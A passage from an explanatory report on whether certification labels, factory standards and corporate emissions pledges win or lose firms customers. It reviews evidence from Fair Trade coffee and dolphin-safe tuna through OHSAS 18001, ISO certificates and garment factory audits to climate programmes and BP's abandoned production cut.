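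Teisl and colleagues used monthly sales data from 3,000 US supermarkets for April 1988 to December 1995. They modelled how shoppers divided their spending among canned tuna, other canned seafood, canned red meat and luncheon meat, allowing for prices, advertising, news coverage, seasons and long-term trends. They then estimated how much tuna's share differed from its expected level once the label appeared.

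The footage had reduced tuna sales, and the label gradually restored some of them. By December 1995, tuna's share of spending on the four products was an estimated 0.7 or 0.9 percentage points higher than it would have been without the label, depending on the version of the model. Two earlier studies, with only 30 months of data after the label appeared, had found no significant effect on demand.

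Teisl and colleagues estimated that in September 1995 the label was worth between half a cent and 1.3 cents a month to a typical household, or about $6 million to $15 million a year across the United States. Their method tends to understate this value and leaves out people who didn't buy tuna.

Virtually all canned tuna sold after 1990 was dolphin-safe, so the tuna study doesn't show that a canner can win customers from its rivals with a label. The label helped tuna as a whole against other canned food, but only by slowing a decline in tuna's share that continued throughout the period. The canners also announced their new fishing policy at the same time, so the label's effect can't be separated from that of the news.

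Bjørner, Hansen and Russell (2004) studied the Nordic Swan, the official environmental label of the Nordic countries, which only some brands carried. They analyzed which brands a panel of Danish households bought from 1997 to early 2001, and estimated that the label was worth 13–18% of the price to buyers of toilet paper. A certified brand that charged 10% more than an otherwise identical rival should then have gained market share, and one that charged 25% more should have lost it. These figures are less reliable than those from the coffee experiments, because manufacturers chose which brands to certify.

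More recent sales figures cover a broader group, products marketed as sustainable. The NYU Stern Center for Sustainable Business's *Sustainable Market Share Index* tracks them in 36 categories that make up about 40% of the US market for packaged consumer goods. These products' share of spending reached 25.4% in 2025, up from 23.8% in 2024 and 14.6% in 2013, according to DairyReporter's *Sustainability marketed products defy headwinds to gain market share, drive sales* (2026).

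This growth shows that sustainability claims haven't kept these products from selling widely, but it is weak evidence about certification. A manufacturer can market a product as sustainable without certifying it, and the share can also rise when firms add claims to products that already sell well. Higher prices also inflate the share, because it measures sales by value. Food Logistics reports in *Sustainability-Marketed Products Capture Nearly Half of CPG Market Growth* that consumers will pay 9% more on average for sustainability features. If these products cost 9% more on average, their share of volume would be about 24%.

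### Who keeps the premium?

When a shopper pays an extra dollar for Fair Trade coffee, the grower doesn't necessarily receive it. Fair Trade rules set what growers are paid but let shops set the retail price. At the time of the supermarket price test, the rules entitled growers to 10 cents a pound above the market price. The beans were already certified, so the rules didn't require any of the extra dollar to go to growers. Many large US retailers charge no premium for Fair Trade coffee. Hainmueller and colleagues presume that these retailers absorb the cost, which can be tiny compared with the cost of shipping, roasting and packaging.

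Growers face a further problem, which de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, trace to the lack of any limit on how much coffee can be certified. A certified cooperative has the right to sell its coffee on Fair Trade terms, but it must still find buyers. It pays to certify all its coffee and earns the premium only on the part that it sells as Fair Trade. Its gain is therefore:

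gain per certified pound = share sold as Fair Trade × premium − cost of certification

Suppose the premium is 10 cents a pound and certification costs 3 cents a pound. If cooperatives could sell all their coffee as Fair Trade, they would gain 7 cents a pound. That gain attracts more cooperatives, which compete for the same buyers, so each sells a smaller share of its coffee on Fair Trade terms. Entry stops when the share falls to 30%, because 30% of 10 cents is 3 cents, which equals the cost of certification. If shoppers became willing to pay more and the premium doubled to 20 cents, more cooperatives would join until the share fell to 15%, and the gain would again be zero.

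De Janvry and colleagues tested this with records from 1997 to 2009 from a Central American association of about 100 coffee cooperatives. The association sometimes sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and the rest as ordinary coffee, so the researchers could compare prices for the same beans.

When coffee prices collapsed in 2001–03, the Fair Trade price was about 60 cents a pound above the market price. But the association sold only 13% of its coffee as Fair Trade at the worst point of the crisis, and never more than 28% in any year. The premium averaged 10.4 cents a pound across all its certified coffee in 2001–03. In 2005–09 it averaged 1.8 cents, while certification cost 3 cents, so growers lost 1.2 cents a pound. Over all 13 years they gained an average of 2.5 cents a pound, worth $20 to $50 a year to the median Guatemalan grower.

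Later evidence from Costa Rica is somewhat more favourable. Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, studied all the country's coffee mills from 1999 to 2014. When the guaranteed minimum price was above the market price, certified mills sold more coffee, received higher prices and earned more revenue. They were also less likely to close. Certification therefore works partly as insurance against low coffee prices, which may explain why cooperatives keep paying for it in years when it loses them money.

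Selection effects could have hidden this benefit. In interviews, Costa Rican cooperatives most often described Fair Trade as something producers turned to when they had trouble selling their coffee. Dragusanu and colleagues therefore compared each mill with itself over time and checked whether certified mills did better in years when the minimum price mattered.

They also found the same surplus of certified coffee, estimating that mills sold only 11% of eligible coffee as Fair Trade. In an area with an average level of certification, farm owners' incomes were 2.2% higher than they would have been with none, while the incomes of intermediaries, who transport, store and sell the coffee, were 2.6% lower. Unskilled workers, who make up 61% of the coffee workforce and are its poorest group, saw no measurable gain.

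These findings support the prediction that adopters gain only while there are few of them relative to willing buyers. Total sales of certified coffee can grow quickly while the average adopter gains almost nothing. In *The business benefits of adopting sustainability standards*, Molenaar (2022) reviewed 40 studies for ISEAL, an organisation whose members run such standards. Even though Molenaar looked for benefits and didn't examine costs in depth, he still described the evidence on price gains and profitability as mixed.

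### What a label needs in order to work

Shoppers first have to notice the label and know what it means. Hainmueller and colleagues surveyed about 450 shoppers in the stores they studied, and 90% could identify what the Fair Trade label represented. In national surveys from 2006 and 2007, only 39% and 23% of American consumers recognised the logo. The same label might therefore sell less coffee in an ordinary supermarket.

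Shoppers also have to believe the label. They can't tell from the product itself whether a farmer received a fair price, and trust in a label can take time to build. Teisl and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that consumers took up to four years to gain full confidence in the dolphin-safe label. Giving shoppers more information doesn't always help. In a survey experiment on carbon-neutral labels, Ozdemir Oluk found that greater transparency about the claim had no effect on people's choices, and that people valued the claim less when the product also carried organic or ethical trade labels.

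Buyers who notice and believe a label must still care enough to pay more for the product. The French Roast and the blend carried the same certification in the same stores, but only the French Roast kept its customers after the price rise.

Finally, the product has to be as good as its rivals in other respects. The coffee experiments used the same beans with and without the label, but a real standard can change the product. When boats stopped chasing dolphins, they caught fewer large yellowfin tuna and more small yellowfin and skipjack, which are less suitable for canning. Teisl and colleagues suggest this lower quality may help explain why canned tuna kept losing market share after it became dolphin-safe.

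## Do certified factories and suppliers win or lose orders?

Most factories sell to other companies. A retailer that orders 50,000 shirts can inspect the factory first, and it risks a scandal if a newspaper later finds children working there. The most direct evidence on whether a standard reduces a firm's sales comes from following a factory's orders or a firm's sales for several years. In studies of US companies and of export factories in 36 countries, firms that met a standard later sold slightly more than similar firms, but a study of listed Chinese manufacturers found the opposite.

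### A certificate for workplace safety

OHSAS 18001, introduced in 1999, is an international standard for managing workplace safety. To earn a certificate, a firm must identify hazards, assess the risks, set up controls, measure how well they work, and pass an audit by an independent organisation. Companies including Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors have asked their suppliers to get this kind of certificate.

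In *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) searched the websites, annual reports and news coverage of 8,477 US-listed manufacturers. They found 374 that had earned the certificate between 1999 and 2011. Of these, 211 had a known certification date and enough financial data to study.

Lo and colleagues compared each of these certified firms with an average of 28 manufacturers from the same broad industry that had between half and twice its assets. Each comparison firm also had to start within 10% of the certified firm on the outcome being studied, such as sales or profitability. They took the starting values from two years before certification, because a firm can spend 6 to 18 months preparing for it.

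Lo and colleagues used the median change among a certified firm's comparison firms as its expected change, and called any difference from that "abnormal". They describe the method as an event study, but it uses the logic of difference-in-differences.

| Outcome, from two years before certification to two years after | Median abnormal change | Certified firms that beat expectations |
|---|---|---|
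| Sales growth | +1.95% | 57% |
| Profit as a percentage of assets | +1.41 points | 59% |
| Operating income per employee | +$3,110 | 59% |

The sales result is the least certain of the three. If the certificate had no effect, chance would produce a median this far from zero up to one time in ten. The gain is also small. A certified firm with a 10% market share would have ended with about 10.2% if every other firm in the market had grown like the comparison firms. More than two in five certified firms did worse than expected.

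Most of the sales gain came in the year after certification, when median abnormal sales growth was 2.6%. Sales did not measurably change during the two years of preparation, although productivity was already rising. If better-run workshops had attracted the new customers, sales should have started to rise earlier. Lo and colleagues infer that customers were responding to the certificate itself, and they expect the gain to fade as more firms obtain one. The gain fits the prediction that early adopters do better than late ones, since only about 4% of listed manufacturers were certified.

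Profit and safety gains were larger in firms with complex operations, which Lo and colleagues identified by high spending on research and development (R&D) or a large workforce relative to assets. A firm that spent 9% of its assets on R&D, rather than the average 5%, gained about one extra percentage point of profitability. Safety gains were also larger in firms that kept little stock in reserve, where one stoppage quickly causes another. But all the traits in the study together explained only 14% of the variation in profit gains.

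Certified firms were already much safer than their industries. Two years before certification, they had 0.089 safety violations per 10,000 employees, about a seventh of the industry figure of 0.641. This doesn't necessarily bias the comparison, because the matched firms were also safer than their industries. Most listed US manufacturers already had a safety system, so certification often extended or replaced one that worked. The study is therefore evidence that a safe firm can gain customers by proving it is safe, but the result may not apply to a dangerous factory, which would have to spend far more to meet the standard and might have to raise its prices.

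The matching also doesn't account for why firms sought certification, such as a plan to expand abroad that would have raised sales anyway. Lo and colleagues found that certified firms were not yet outperforming the others in the year before the study's starting point. This makes an existing lead unlikely, but it doesn't rule out plans that had yet to affect sales.

### Does the certificate mean safer work?

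Buyers may reward a safety certificate even if it reveals little about safety. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified. Interviewers asked managers about accidents over the previous two years and checked their answers against outside records where possible.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
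|---|---|---|
| Minor (requiring time off work) | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms had more deaths, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Deaths at work are rare, so a few firms could account for this result. After Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues adjusted for firms' sector and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents. But certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents and almost none of the variation in serious ones.

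Certification was also more common in more dangerous industries. Across 51 industries, the share of firms certified had a correlation of about 0.6 with the rate of minor or serious accidents. This is compatible with the American finding, because the safest firms in a dangerous industry may be the ones that seek certification. The Spanish survey covered one point in time, so it can't show whether accidents fell after firms adopted the standard.

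A firm can therefore win sales with a safety certificate without becoming much safer. Its profitability can also fall even as sales rise. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Fan and Lo of 44 US fashion and textile companies, in which certification raised sales but lowered profit relative to assets.

### Orders at export factories

Distelhorst and Locke (2018), in *Does Compliance Pay?*, studied factories that had met a standard, not just adopted one. Their data came from a sourcing agent, a company that connects retailers and clothing brands with factories. The agent had written a code of conduct on pay, working hours, safety and pollution. Its auditors visited each factory for one or two days and gave it a grade from A to D, which prospective buyers could see. Distelhorst and Locke counted an A or B as compliant.

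The main analysis covered 2,447 factories from 2009 to 2012, mostly in Asia. In 2012, compliant factories received orders worth an average of $4.1 million, 64% more than the $2.5 million average for other factories. But compliant factories were also larger, more punctual and more likely to make clothes, so Distelhorst and Locke made two further comparisons.

| Comparison | Extra annual orders at a compliant factory |
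|---|---|
| Compliant and noncompliant factories in 2012 | $1.6 million |
| The same, adjusted for country, product, workforce, punctuality and quality | $926,000 |
| The same factory when compliant and when not, 2009–2012 | $111,000 |

The last estimate is the most credible because it removes every fixed difference between factories. Most of the raw gap therefore appears to be a selection effect. The $111,000 gain equals 4% of average orders, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 7%. This method could miss part of the benefit, because it also removes any orders a factory wins every year through a long-standing reputation for good conduct.

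The 4% figure also understates how much a typical factory's orders changed, because Distelhorst and Locke divided the dollar gain by mean orders, which a few very large factories pull up. Their model estimates proportional changes, and its coefficient implies that a given factory's orders rose by roughly 15%. In the half of factories with fewer workers, the estimated gain was 7–10% of average orders.

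Orders also fell at factories that dropped out of compliance, compared with those that stayed compliant, although this pattern was weaker. The estimated gain from compliance was bigger in a larger sample of 5,722 factories. When Distelhorst and Locke allowed each factory to have its own growth trend, the estimate was about as large as in the main analysis but less certain, with a confidence interval that included zero.

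These figures cover only orders placed through one agent. A factory's other customers might not care about its audit grade, and some might leave if its prices rose. Its total sales could then stay flat or fall even as orders through the agent grew. The agent also supplied only the value of each factory's orders, so an increase could reflect larger quantities or higher prices.

Whether compliance brings more orders or higher prices matters a lot for profit. Distelhorst and Locke illustrate this with an assumed profit margin of 2%. At that margin, a factory with $1 million in sales spends $980,000 and earns $20,000. If compliance brings 4% more orders at the same price and costs rise in proportion, profit rises to $20,800. If buyers instead pay 4% more for the same goods, profit triples to $60,000. Neither figure includes the cost of complying.

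### Why most factories still did not comply

Orders rose with compliance, but Distelhorst and Locke (2019) note in *Labour standards in Asian export factories* that more than three-quarters of the factories failed to comply in the final year. One likely reason is that the reward was small. At a 2% margin, an extra $111,000 of orders would bring in about $2,200 of profit a year. The average factory in the main analysis had 660 workers, so that is little more than $3 per worker, which would cover little of the cost of paying for unpaid overtime or adding fire exits. If the whole gain came from higher prices, the factory would have about $168 per worker to spend.

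The audit results fit this explanation. Factories met the code's rules on child labour in 99% of cases and its rules on forced labour almost as often. They met the rules on wages and benefits in only 55% of cases, on working hours in 54%, and on health and safety in 27%. Many of the rules that factories broke most often, such as the requirement to pay the full overtime rate, keep costing money to follow. However, child and forced labour may be easier to hide from a visiting auditor than a blocked exit.

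Noncompliant factories still received about two-thirds of the total value of orders in the sample in 2012. The agent's customers evidently preferred compliant factories but did not insist on them. A factory manager who expected to keep most orders without complying had little reason to make expensive changes.

### Certificates for quality and environmental management

ISO 9001 is an international standard for quality management rather than safety, labour or the environment, but it is a useful comparison because it aims to improve how firms work. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, Levine and Toffel found that adopters were far less likely to close than non-adopters. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster.

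More non-adopters closed, so the survivors were probably relatively strong, yet adopters still outgrew them. But good management might explain both why a company sought the certificate and why it survived. Injury rates fell slightly at adopters, but total injury costs did not.

The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is less favourable. *Maintaining stability while boosting growth?* covers manufacturers listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2004 to 2016. The researchers matched adopters with non-adopters that had been about as likely to seek certification, based on traits such as size, age, debts and existing certificates. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the 682 matched firms.

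Adopters' annual sales growth fell by 5 percentage points relative to that of non-adopters. The gap took years to appear:

| Years since certification | Change in annual sales growth relative to non-adopters |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | −0.2 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| 3–5 | −4.8 points |
| 6–8 | −9.5 points |

Certification also reduced adopters' financial risk by about 5% of its usual level. The researchers measured this risk by how much a firm's share price moves for reasons specific to the firm. They found no effect on profit relative to assets or on shareholders' returns.

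If the sales estimates are right, adopters lost a lot of market share. Suppose a non-adopter grows by 12% a year for nine years. An adopter that keeps pace for three years, then grows 4.8 percentage points more slowly for three and 9.5 points more slowly for the last three, ends up with sales about a third lower. This loss seems too large for the cost of certification to explain. According to a US survey the researchers cite, adopting ISO 14001 initially costs a firm with ten factories between $250,000 and $1 million. The typical adopter in the Chinese sample had annual sales of about 1.5 billion yuan, or more than $200 million.

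The researchers suggest that standard procedures make managers cautious and slow to pursue new opportunities, but they call this tentative and did not test it. A simpler possibility is that fast-growing firms sought certification and then slowed down, as fast-growing firms usually do. Even after matching, adopters' sales had been growing by 16.3% a year before certification, against 12.1% for non-adopters. If that gap had closed, the estimate would have shown a fall of about 4 percentage points, close to the 5 points the researchers attribute to ISO 14001. This would not fully explain why the shortfall kept growing in the later years.

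The Chinese study therefore suggests that adopters can lose sales slowly, but it is weak evidence of how much they lose. Lo and colleagues followed the American firms for only two years after certification, and the Chinese adopters had not fallen behind by that point either. A longer study of the American firms might have found a different result.

### Why the results differ

Whether a standard wins orders depends partly on who buys the product and what the buyer gets from the standard. A company that buys parts from an ISO 9001 supplier hopes to receive fewer defective ones. Safer working conditions or cleaner production may not change the parts, so a buyer has to value them for some other reason. Retailers may value them to protect their reputations, because shoppers know their names. In Distelhorst and Locke's data, retailers made 79% of the purchases, and buyers based in North America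 or western Europe made 92%. A factory that sells bolts to other factories may have no customers with this concern about reputation.

The effect on orders probably also depends on how many rivals already have the certificate. Only about one in 25 US-listed manufacturers had OHSAS 18001, so it could help a supplier stand out. In China, 1,318 of the 2,100 listed manufacturers in the database had adopted ISO 14001 by the end of the study. A certificate that common may help a firm keep a customer that requires it, but it won't help the firm take many orders from rivals that also have it.

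Crowding can explain why a certificate brings no gain, but not why sales growth falls. Crowding should also leave early adopters better off than late ones, but the Chinese results don't show this. Relative to non-adopters, sales growth fell by 5.7 points at early adopters and 4.5 points at late ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The same researchers found no significant effect of ISO 9001 or OHSAS 18001 on Chinese firms' sales growth, so the gains in the United States may not carry over to other countries.

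Pressure from activists may give buyers a reason to care about compliance. Clothing brands have faced campaigns against sweatshops for decades, while makers of cookware and home furnishings have faced much less pressure. In Distelhorst and Locke's data, clothing was the only product group in which compliance had a statistically significant effect on orders, and the estimate was about three times the next largest. This pattern is only suggestive, because the estimates for furniture, toys and cookware are so imprecise that each is compatible with an effect as large as the one for clothing.

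Distelhorst and Locke cite two studies with similar findings. Oka (2012) found that importers concerned about their reputations rewarded compliant Cambodian factories with long-term business. Those factories belonged to a monitoring programme run by international organisations, so the result may not apply where buyers have less reliable information. Harrison and Scorse (2010) found that the Indonesian export industries most exposed to the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s raised wages without any discernible effect on employment. This suggests that higher wages did not drive away enough buyers to force large layoffs, but orders or profits may still have fallen.

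A standard can also improve how a firm works, which makes it easier to keep prices down. Fewer accidents mean less sick leave, lower insurance premiums and fewer replacements to train. The rise in productivity among certified US firms is consistent with this, though it could also reflect better management in general. Compliant export factories were also slightly better suppliers, delivering 75% of orders on time, compared with 71% for other factories, and passing 94% of quality inspections, compared with 91%.

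Better operations don't seem to explain the extra orders at export factories, however. When Distelhorst and Locke adjusted for changes in punctuality and quality, the estimated gain from compliance barely changed. Buyers may have valued compliance itself, or factories may have improved in ways the agent did not record.

If a standard pays for itself through better operations, we can learn little from its sales record about how a lasting cost affects a firm. Living wages, which cover a family's basic needs, are a harder test. Distelhorst and Locke cite an estimate that paying them would raise the prices of garments from China and Vietnam by 2% to 12%. Even if the 4% gain in orders came entirely from higher prices, it would cover only the lower part of that range. A factory near the top of the range would have to find buyers willing to pay several per cent more, accept a lower profit or lose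 orders to factories that pay lower wages.

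## What do emissions pledges cost the firms that make them, and are they kept?

A firm can announce an emissions pledge years before it spends anything on keeping it, whereas a factory has to pass an audit to earn a certificate. Investors expected some pledges to be expensive, and share prices fell by about 1% when firms joined one US climate programme. In two other US programmes, members as a group may have cut pollution no faster than firms that stayed out. Researchers have mostly measured share prices and emissions, so there is little direct evidence on whether pledges drive customers away.

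### How investors reacted to Climate Leaders

The EPA started its Climate Leaders programme in 2002. A firm that joined had to measure its greenhouse gas emissions, set a goal for cutting them over the next five to ten years, and report its progress every year. In return, it received technical advice and good publicity. The average goal was a 16% cut over nearly seven years.

Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, ran an event study of these announcements, excluding any that coincided with other major company news, such as an earnings report. They measured the unexplained change in each firm's share price over the three trading days centered on the announcement. For comparison, they did the same for firms that endorsed the Ceres Principles, a general code of environmental conduct with no specific targets.

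| Announcement | Firms | Average unexplained change in share price | Firms whose shares rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining Climate Leaders | 58 | −1.00% | 19 / 39 |
| Setting a specific goal under Climate Leaders | 16 | −1.13% | 4 / 12 |
| Endorsing the Ceres Principles | 19 | +0.45% (indistinguishable from zero) | 12 / 7 |

Firms that joined Climate Leaders lost an average of about $3 billion in market value. A few giant companies dominate that average. The median member was worth about $28 billion, so a 1% fall would have cost it $280 million.

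Share prices fell most at fast-growing firms and at firms whose shareholders had few rights. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn measured shareholder rights by counting how many of 18 possible company rules restricting those rights each firm had; the average was between nine and ten. Each additional rule was associated with a further fall of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. They suggest that managers have more freedom to spend money in ways shareholders would reject when shareholders have few rights. Investors may have thought that fast-growing firms would find it harder to cut emissions while expanding, or they may have taken the pledge as a sign that the firm had run out of better investments.

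Firms were also more likely to join if activist shareholders had filed climate resolutions against them. This helps explain why firms joined a programme that investors disliked.

The result depends partly on leaving out announcements from the autumn of 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices extremely volatile. With those 13 announcements included, the average change across all three groups shrinks from −0.7% to −0.2%, which could be due to chance. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table.

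### Why a fall in share price is not a loss of customers

A firm's share price can easily fall by 1% without the firm losing any customers. Among Climate Leaders members, the median market value was $28 billion and the median annual sales were $9.9 billion. For a firm with both, a 1% fall is $280 million. If investors take $20 off a firm's value for every dollar of annual profit they expect it to lose permanently, that fall means they expect profit to be $14 million a year lower, which is 0.14% of sales. Spending $14 million a year on cleaner equipment would be enough to cause it.

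Rivals' share prices are a better clue to whether investors expected members to lose customers. If they did, rivals' shares should have risen, because rivals would gain that business. But when a firm joined Climate Leaders, its rivals' shares showed no measurable change. When a firm set a specific goal, its rivals' shares fell in 13 of 15 cases, by an average of 0.5%. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn suggest that investors may have taken these goals as a sign that the whole industry was more likely to be regulated.

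A gain spread over many rivals might be too small to detect, but the firms that joined were usually much bigger than their rivals, so even a small shift in their business should have mattered to the rivals. Investors seem to have expected higher costs at the member firms more than lost customers.

### A stricter programme with no measurable fall

The Chicago Climate Exchange, which began trading in 2003, was stricter than Climate Leaders. Its members made legally binding commitments to cut their emissions to 6% below their 1998–2001 average by 2010. Independent auditors checked their reports, and members that cut more than they had to could sell their spare allowances.

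A later event study of 20 firms that joined the exchange, using the same three-day window, found no measurable share price reaction. If investors simply disliked the cost of cutting emissions, these shares should have fallen at least as much as those in the earlier study. With only 20 firms, the study could have missed a fall of 1%. Investors may also have seen a benefit that offset the cost, because the exchange gave its members practice at trading emissions before the government required it.

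Share price movements after a June 2009 vote support the second explanation. The US House of Representatives narrowly passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a compulsory national carbon market. Over the next two trading days, the shares of exchange members rose by about 0.8% more than expected, after adjusting for their industries. Climate Leaders members saw no measurable gain. The estimate for exchange members is only moderately certain because it rests on 31 firms.

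This result fits the prediction that adopters gain when a voluntary standard looks likely to become law, but the gain depended on politics. The Senate abandoned the bill in July 2010, and a few months later the exchange announced that it would close, saying firms had lost interest in trading emissions without a law.

### Did members pay the cost?

Researchers have compared the pollution of firms that joined voluntary programmes with that of firms that didn't. They did this to find out whether firms went on to spend money on their pledges, which share prices don't show.

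Firms that joined the EPA's 33/50 programme promised to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The EPA reported that releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But the programme set no target for individual firms and had no penalty for missing the overall goal or dropping out.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied releases from 1991 to 1995. They used figures that facilities had to report by law, which reduces the risk that members exaggerated their progress.

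| Fall in releases of the 17 chemicals, 1991–95 | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| 368 publicly traded firms | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All 7,430 firms in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 2,034 facilities owned by the publicly traded firms that joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Members did better than non-members in the full set of firms but not among publicly traded ones. Vidovic and Khanna's main analysis covers the facilities in the last row. All belonged to firms that had joined, but only 126 had made their own commitments. After adjusting for differences such as size, past releases and pressure from regulators, Vidovic and Khanna found no link between a facility's commitment and the fall in its releases.

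This comparison could miss some of the programme's effect, because a company that joined might have cut releases at facilities that had made no separate commitment, and those facilities count as non-participants. Vidovic and Khanna note that an earlier study by Bi and Khanna, which also included facilities owned by firms outside the programme, found that participants reduced their releases. The dispute is unsettled, but the programme can't explain the whole decline, because firms that never joined also cut their releases by 30% to 44%.

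Climate Challenge, a programme for US electricity companies, shows why an average for all members can mislead. The US Department of Energy and the industry's trade associations agreed on the programme in 1994, and utilities promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. The industry hoped to show that regulation was unnecessary. Each utility chose its own commitment and could leave at any time without penalty.

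Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 132 large utilities: 62 early joiners that signed up at the official launch in March 1995, 21 late joiners that signed later, and 49 that never joined. Early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity more than non-participants did, but late joiners and members as a whole did not.

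Early and late joiners had different reasons for joining. Early joiners tended to be larger and better known, operated in states whose politicians favoured environmental laws, and had already spent more on pollution controls. Late joiners had spent less on those controls than utilities that never joined. By October 1996 the government was announcing that members had promised almost half of the emissions cuts the United States had pledged internationally. A utility that joined after that could share the credit while doing little, and probably expected the programme to look successful without its help.

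An earlier version of *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* describes the late joiners' behaviour as free riding. These free riders had joined the agreement rather than staying outside it and undercutting its members. A firm that signs a pledge and ignores it gets a member's reputation while keeping its costs as low as a non-member's.

### What happened to targets for 2020

Many large companies set themselves emissions targets to meet by 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined the outcomes in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*. They used records from CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies. They found 1,041 firms with targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

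| Outcome | Firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed to achieve it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the final result | 320 | 30.7% |

The 320 firms that stopped reporting on their targets hadn't necessarily failed. Some replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and on average the 320 firms cut their emissions about as much as the firms that achieved their targets. But Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of these targets from the firms' own emissions data, and 63% of those would have ended in failure. If the same was true of all 320 firms, about 290 of the 1,041 firms, or 28%, missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported a failure.

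Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them. The firms that failed had not set unusually ambitious targets. Disappearances were more common in industries with high emissions. In the energy sector, only two firms reported a failure, but about 39% stopped reporting on their targets. Firms in health care and finance, which emit relatively little, were among the most likely to succeed. This suggests that firms tended to meet their targets where it cost little to do so.

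The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed to meet their pledges, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered just three of the failures, all at firms that had admitted them, but covered 48 of the firms that succeeded.

Jiang and colleagues looked for penalties for missing the targets and found none that were significant. Share prices and trading volume did not react significantly when the results came out. Compared with firms that met their targets, those that failed saw no significant worsening in the tone of their media coverage or in their environmental ratings, and their shareholders did not file significantly more environmental proposals against them. Yet when firms first announced these targets, their media coverage had become more favourable and their environmental ratings had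 risen.

Two of the three failures that reached the news may have been exceptions. From the day before the news story to ten days after it, shares in the food company Kraft Heinz fell about 5.8% more than expected, and shares in the delivery company FedEx fell about 4.2% more. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Other news could easily have moved two share prices over such a long period, so this is weak evidence that publicity leads to punishment. If it does, firms have a reason to keep quiet about their failures.

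The original announcements of the 2020 targets didn't measurably move share prices either, unlike the Climate Leaders announcements. Jiang and colleagues had usable dates for only 90 firms, so they could have missed a small fall. Investors may also have doubted that firms would spend much on targets that nobody enforced. In that case, they would have had no cost to price in when a firm set a target, and none to remove when it dropped one.

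Jiang and colleagues relied on firms' own reports to CDP of their progress, and left out firms that had stopped reporting altogether. The study didn't measure sales, so it doesn't show whether customers cared about the results. It also covered only firms that had set targets, which were worth more and had better environmental records than other firms that reported to CDP.

Most companies have not openly abandoned their climate promises. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, a review of targets set by governments and large companies, found that rollbacks were still the exception, although a climate alliance of banks closed down that year. This is compatible with what happened to the 2020 targets, because a firm can keep a 2050 target for decades at little cost and may only have to choose between paying to meet it and dropping it as the deadline approaches.

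### BP's promise to produce less

Most firms can meet an emissions target without selling less, for example by buying cleaner electricity. But in 2020 the oil company BP made a promise that would directly reduce its sales. By 2030, it would produce 40% less oil and gas than in 2019, when it produced the equivalent of about 2.6 million barrels of oil a day. If world production stayed the same, BP's market share by volume would also fall by 40%.

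BP's oil is much the same as anyone else's, so BP was unlikely to make up for the lost volume by charging a higher price, and other companies could supply the missing barrels. BP could offset some of the loss by selling oil fields, but the buyers would probably keep pumping, so the oil would still reach the market.

BP weakened the promise in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025:

| Year of announcement | Production goal for 2030 (barrels a day) | Change from 2019 |
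|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 1.6 million | −40% |
| 2023 | about 2 million | about −25% |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5 million | about −4% to −12% |

Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) puts BP's 2024 production at 2.36 million barrels a day, so the latest goal allows production to stay level or grow slightly. BP also cut its planned spending on renewable energy and similar businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and raised its spending on oil and gas to $10 billion a year.

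Investors had been pressing BP to change its strategy. Its shares had done worse than those of Shell and Exxon, according to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025), and Elliott Investment Management, a fund known for pushing companies to change course, had built a 5% stake. Murray Auchincloss, then BP's chief executive, said the company had gone "too far, too fast", according to the trade publication Riviera.

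BP's profits had also fallen. Riviera gives its 2024 profit as $8.9 billion, down by more than a third from 2023. Profit after tax, a different measure, fell from $15.2 billion to $381 million, according to Fortune (2025), which attributes the fall to higher costs and weaker oil and gas prices. Auchincloss also pointed to the pandemic, a recession and the war in Ukraine. BP had given up its almost 20% stake in the Russian oil company Rosneft after Russia's invasion.

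Weaker oil prices can't fully explain why BP did worse than its rivals, because they hurt Shell and Exxon too. The loss of the Rosneft stake and BP's higher costs might explain some of the gap. Investors may also have disliked BP's spending on renewable energy, which was a separate decision from its pledge to produce less. With one company and so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the gap the pledge caused.

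Loss of market share is unlikely to be why BP dropped its pledge. Its output in 2024 was only about 9% below the 2019 level, and some of that fall may have had other causes. Most of the promised cut, and therefore most of the loss of market share, still lay ahead, so BP's sales record can't show what keeping the promise would have cost. BP's experience suggests that pressure from investors can end a costly pledge before rivals have had time to take much business.

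## Does it help when a whole industry adopts the standard together?

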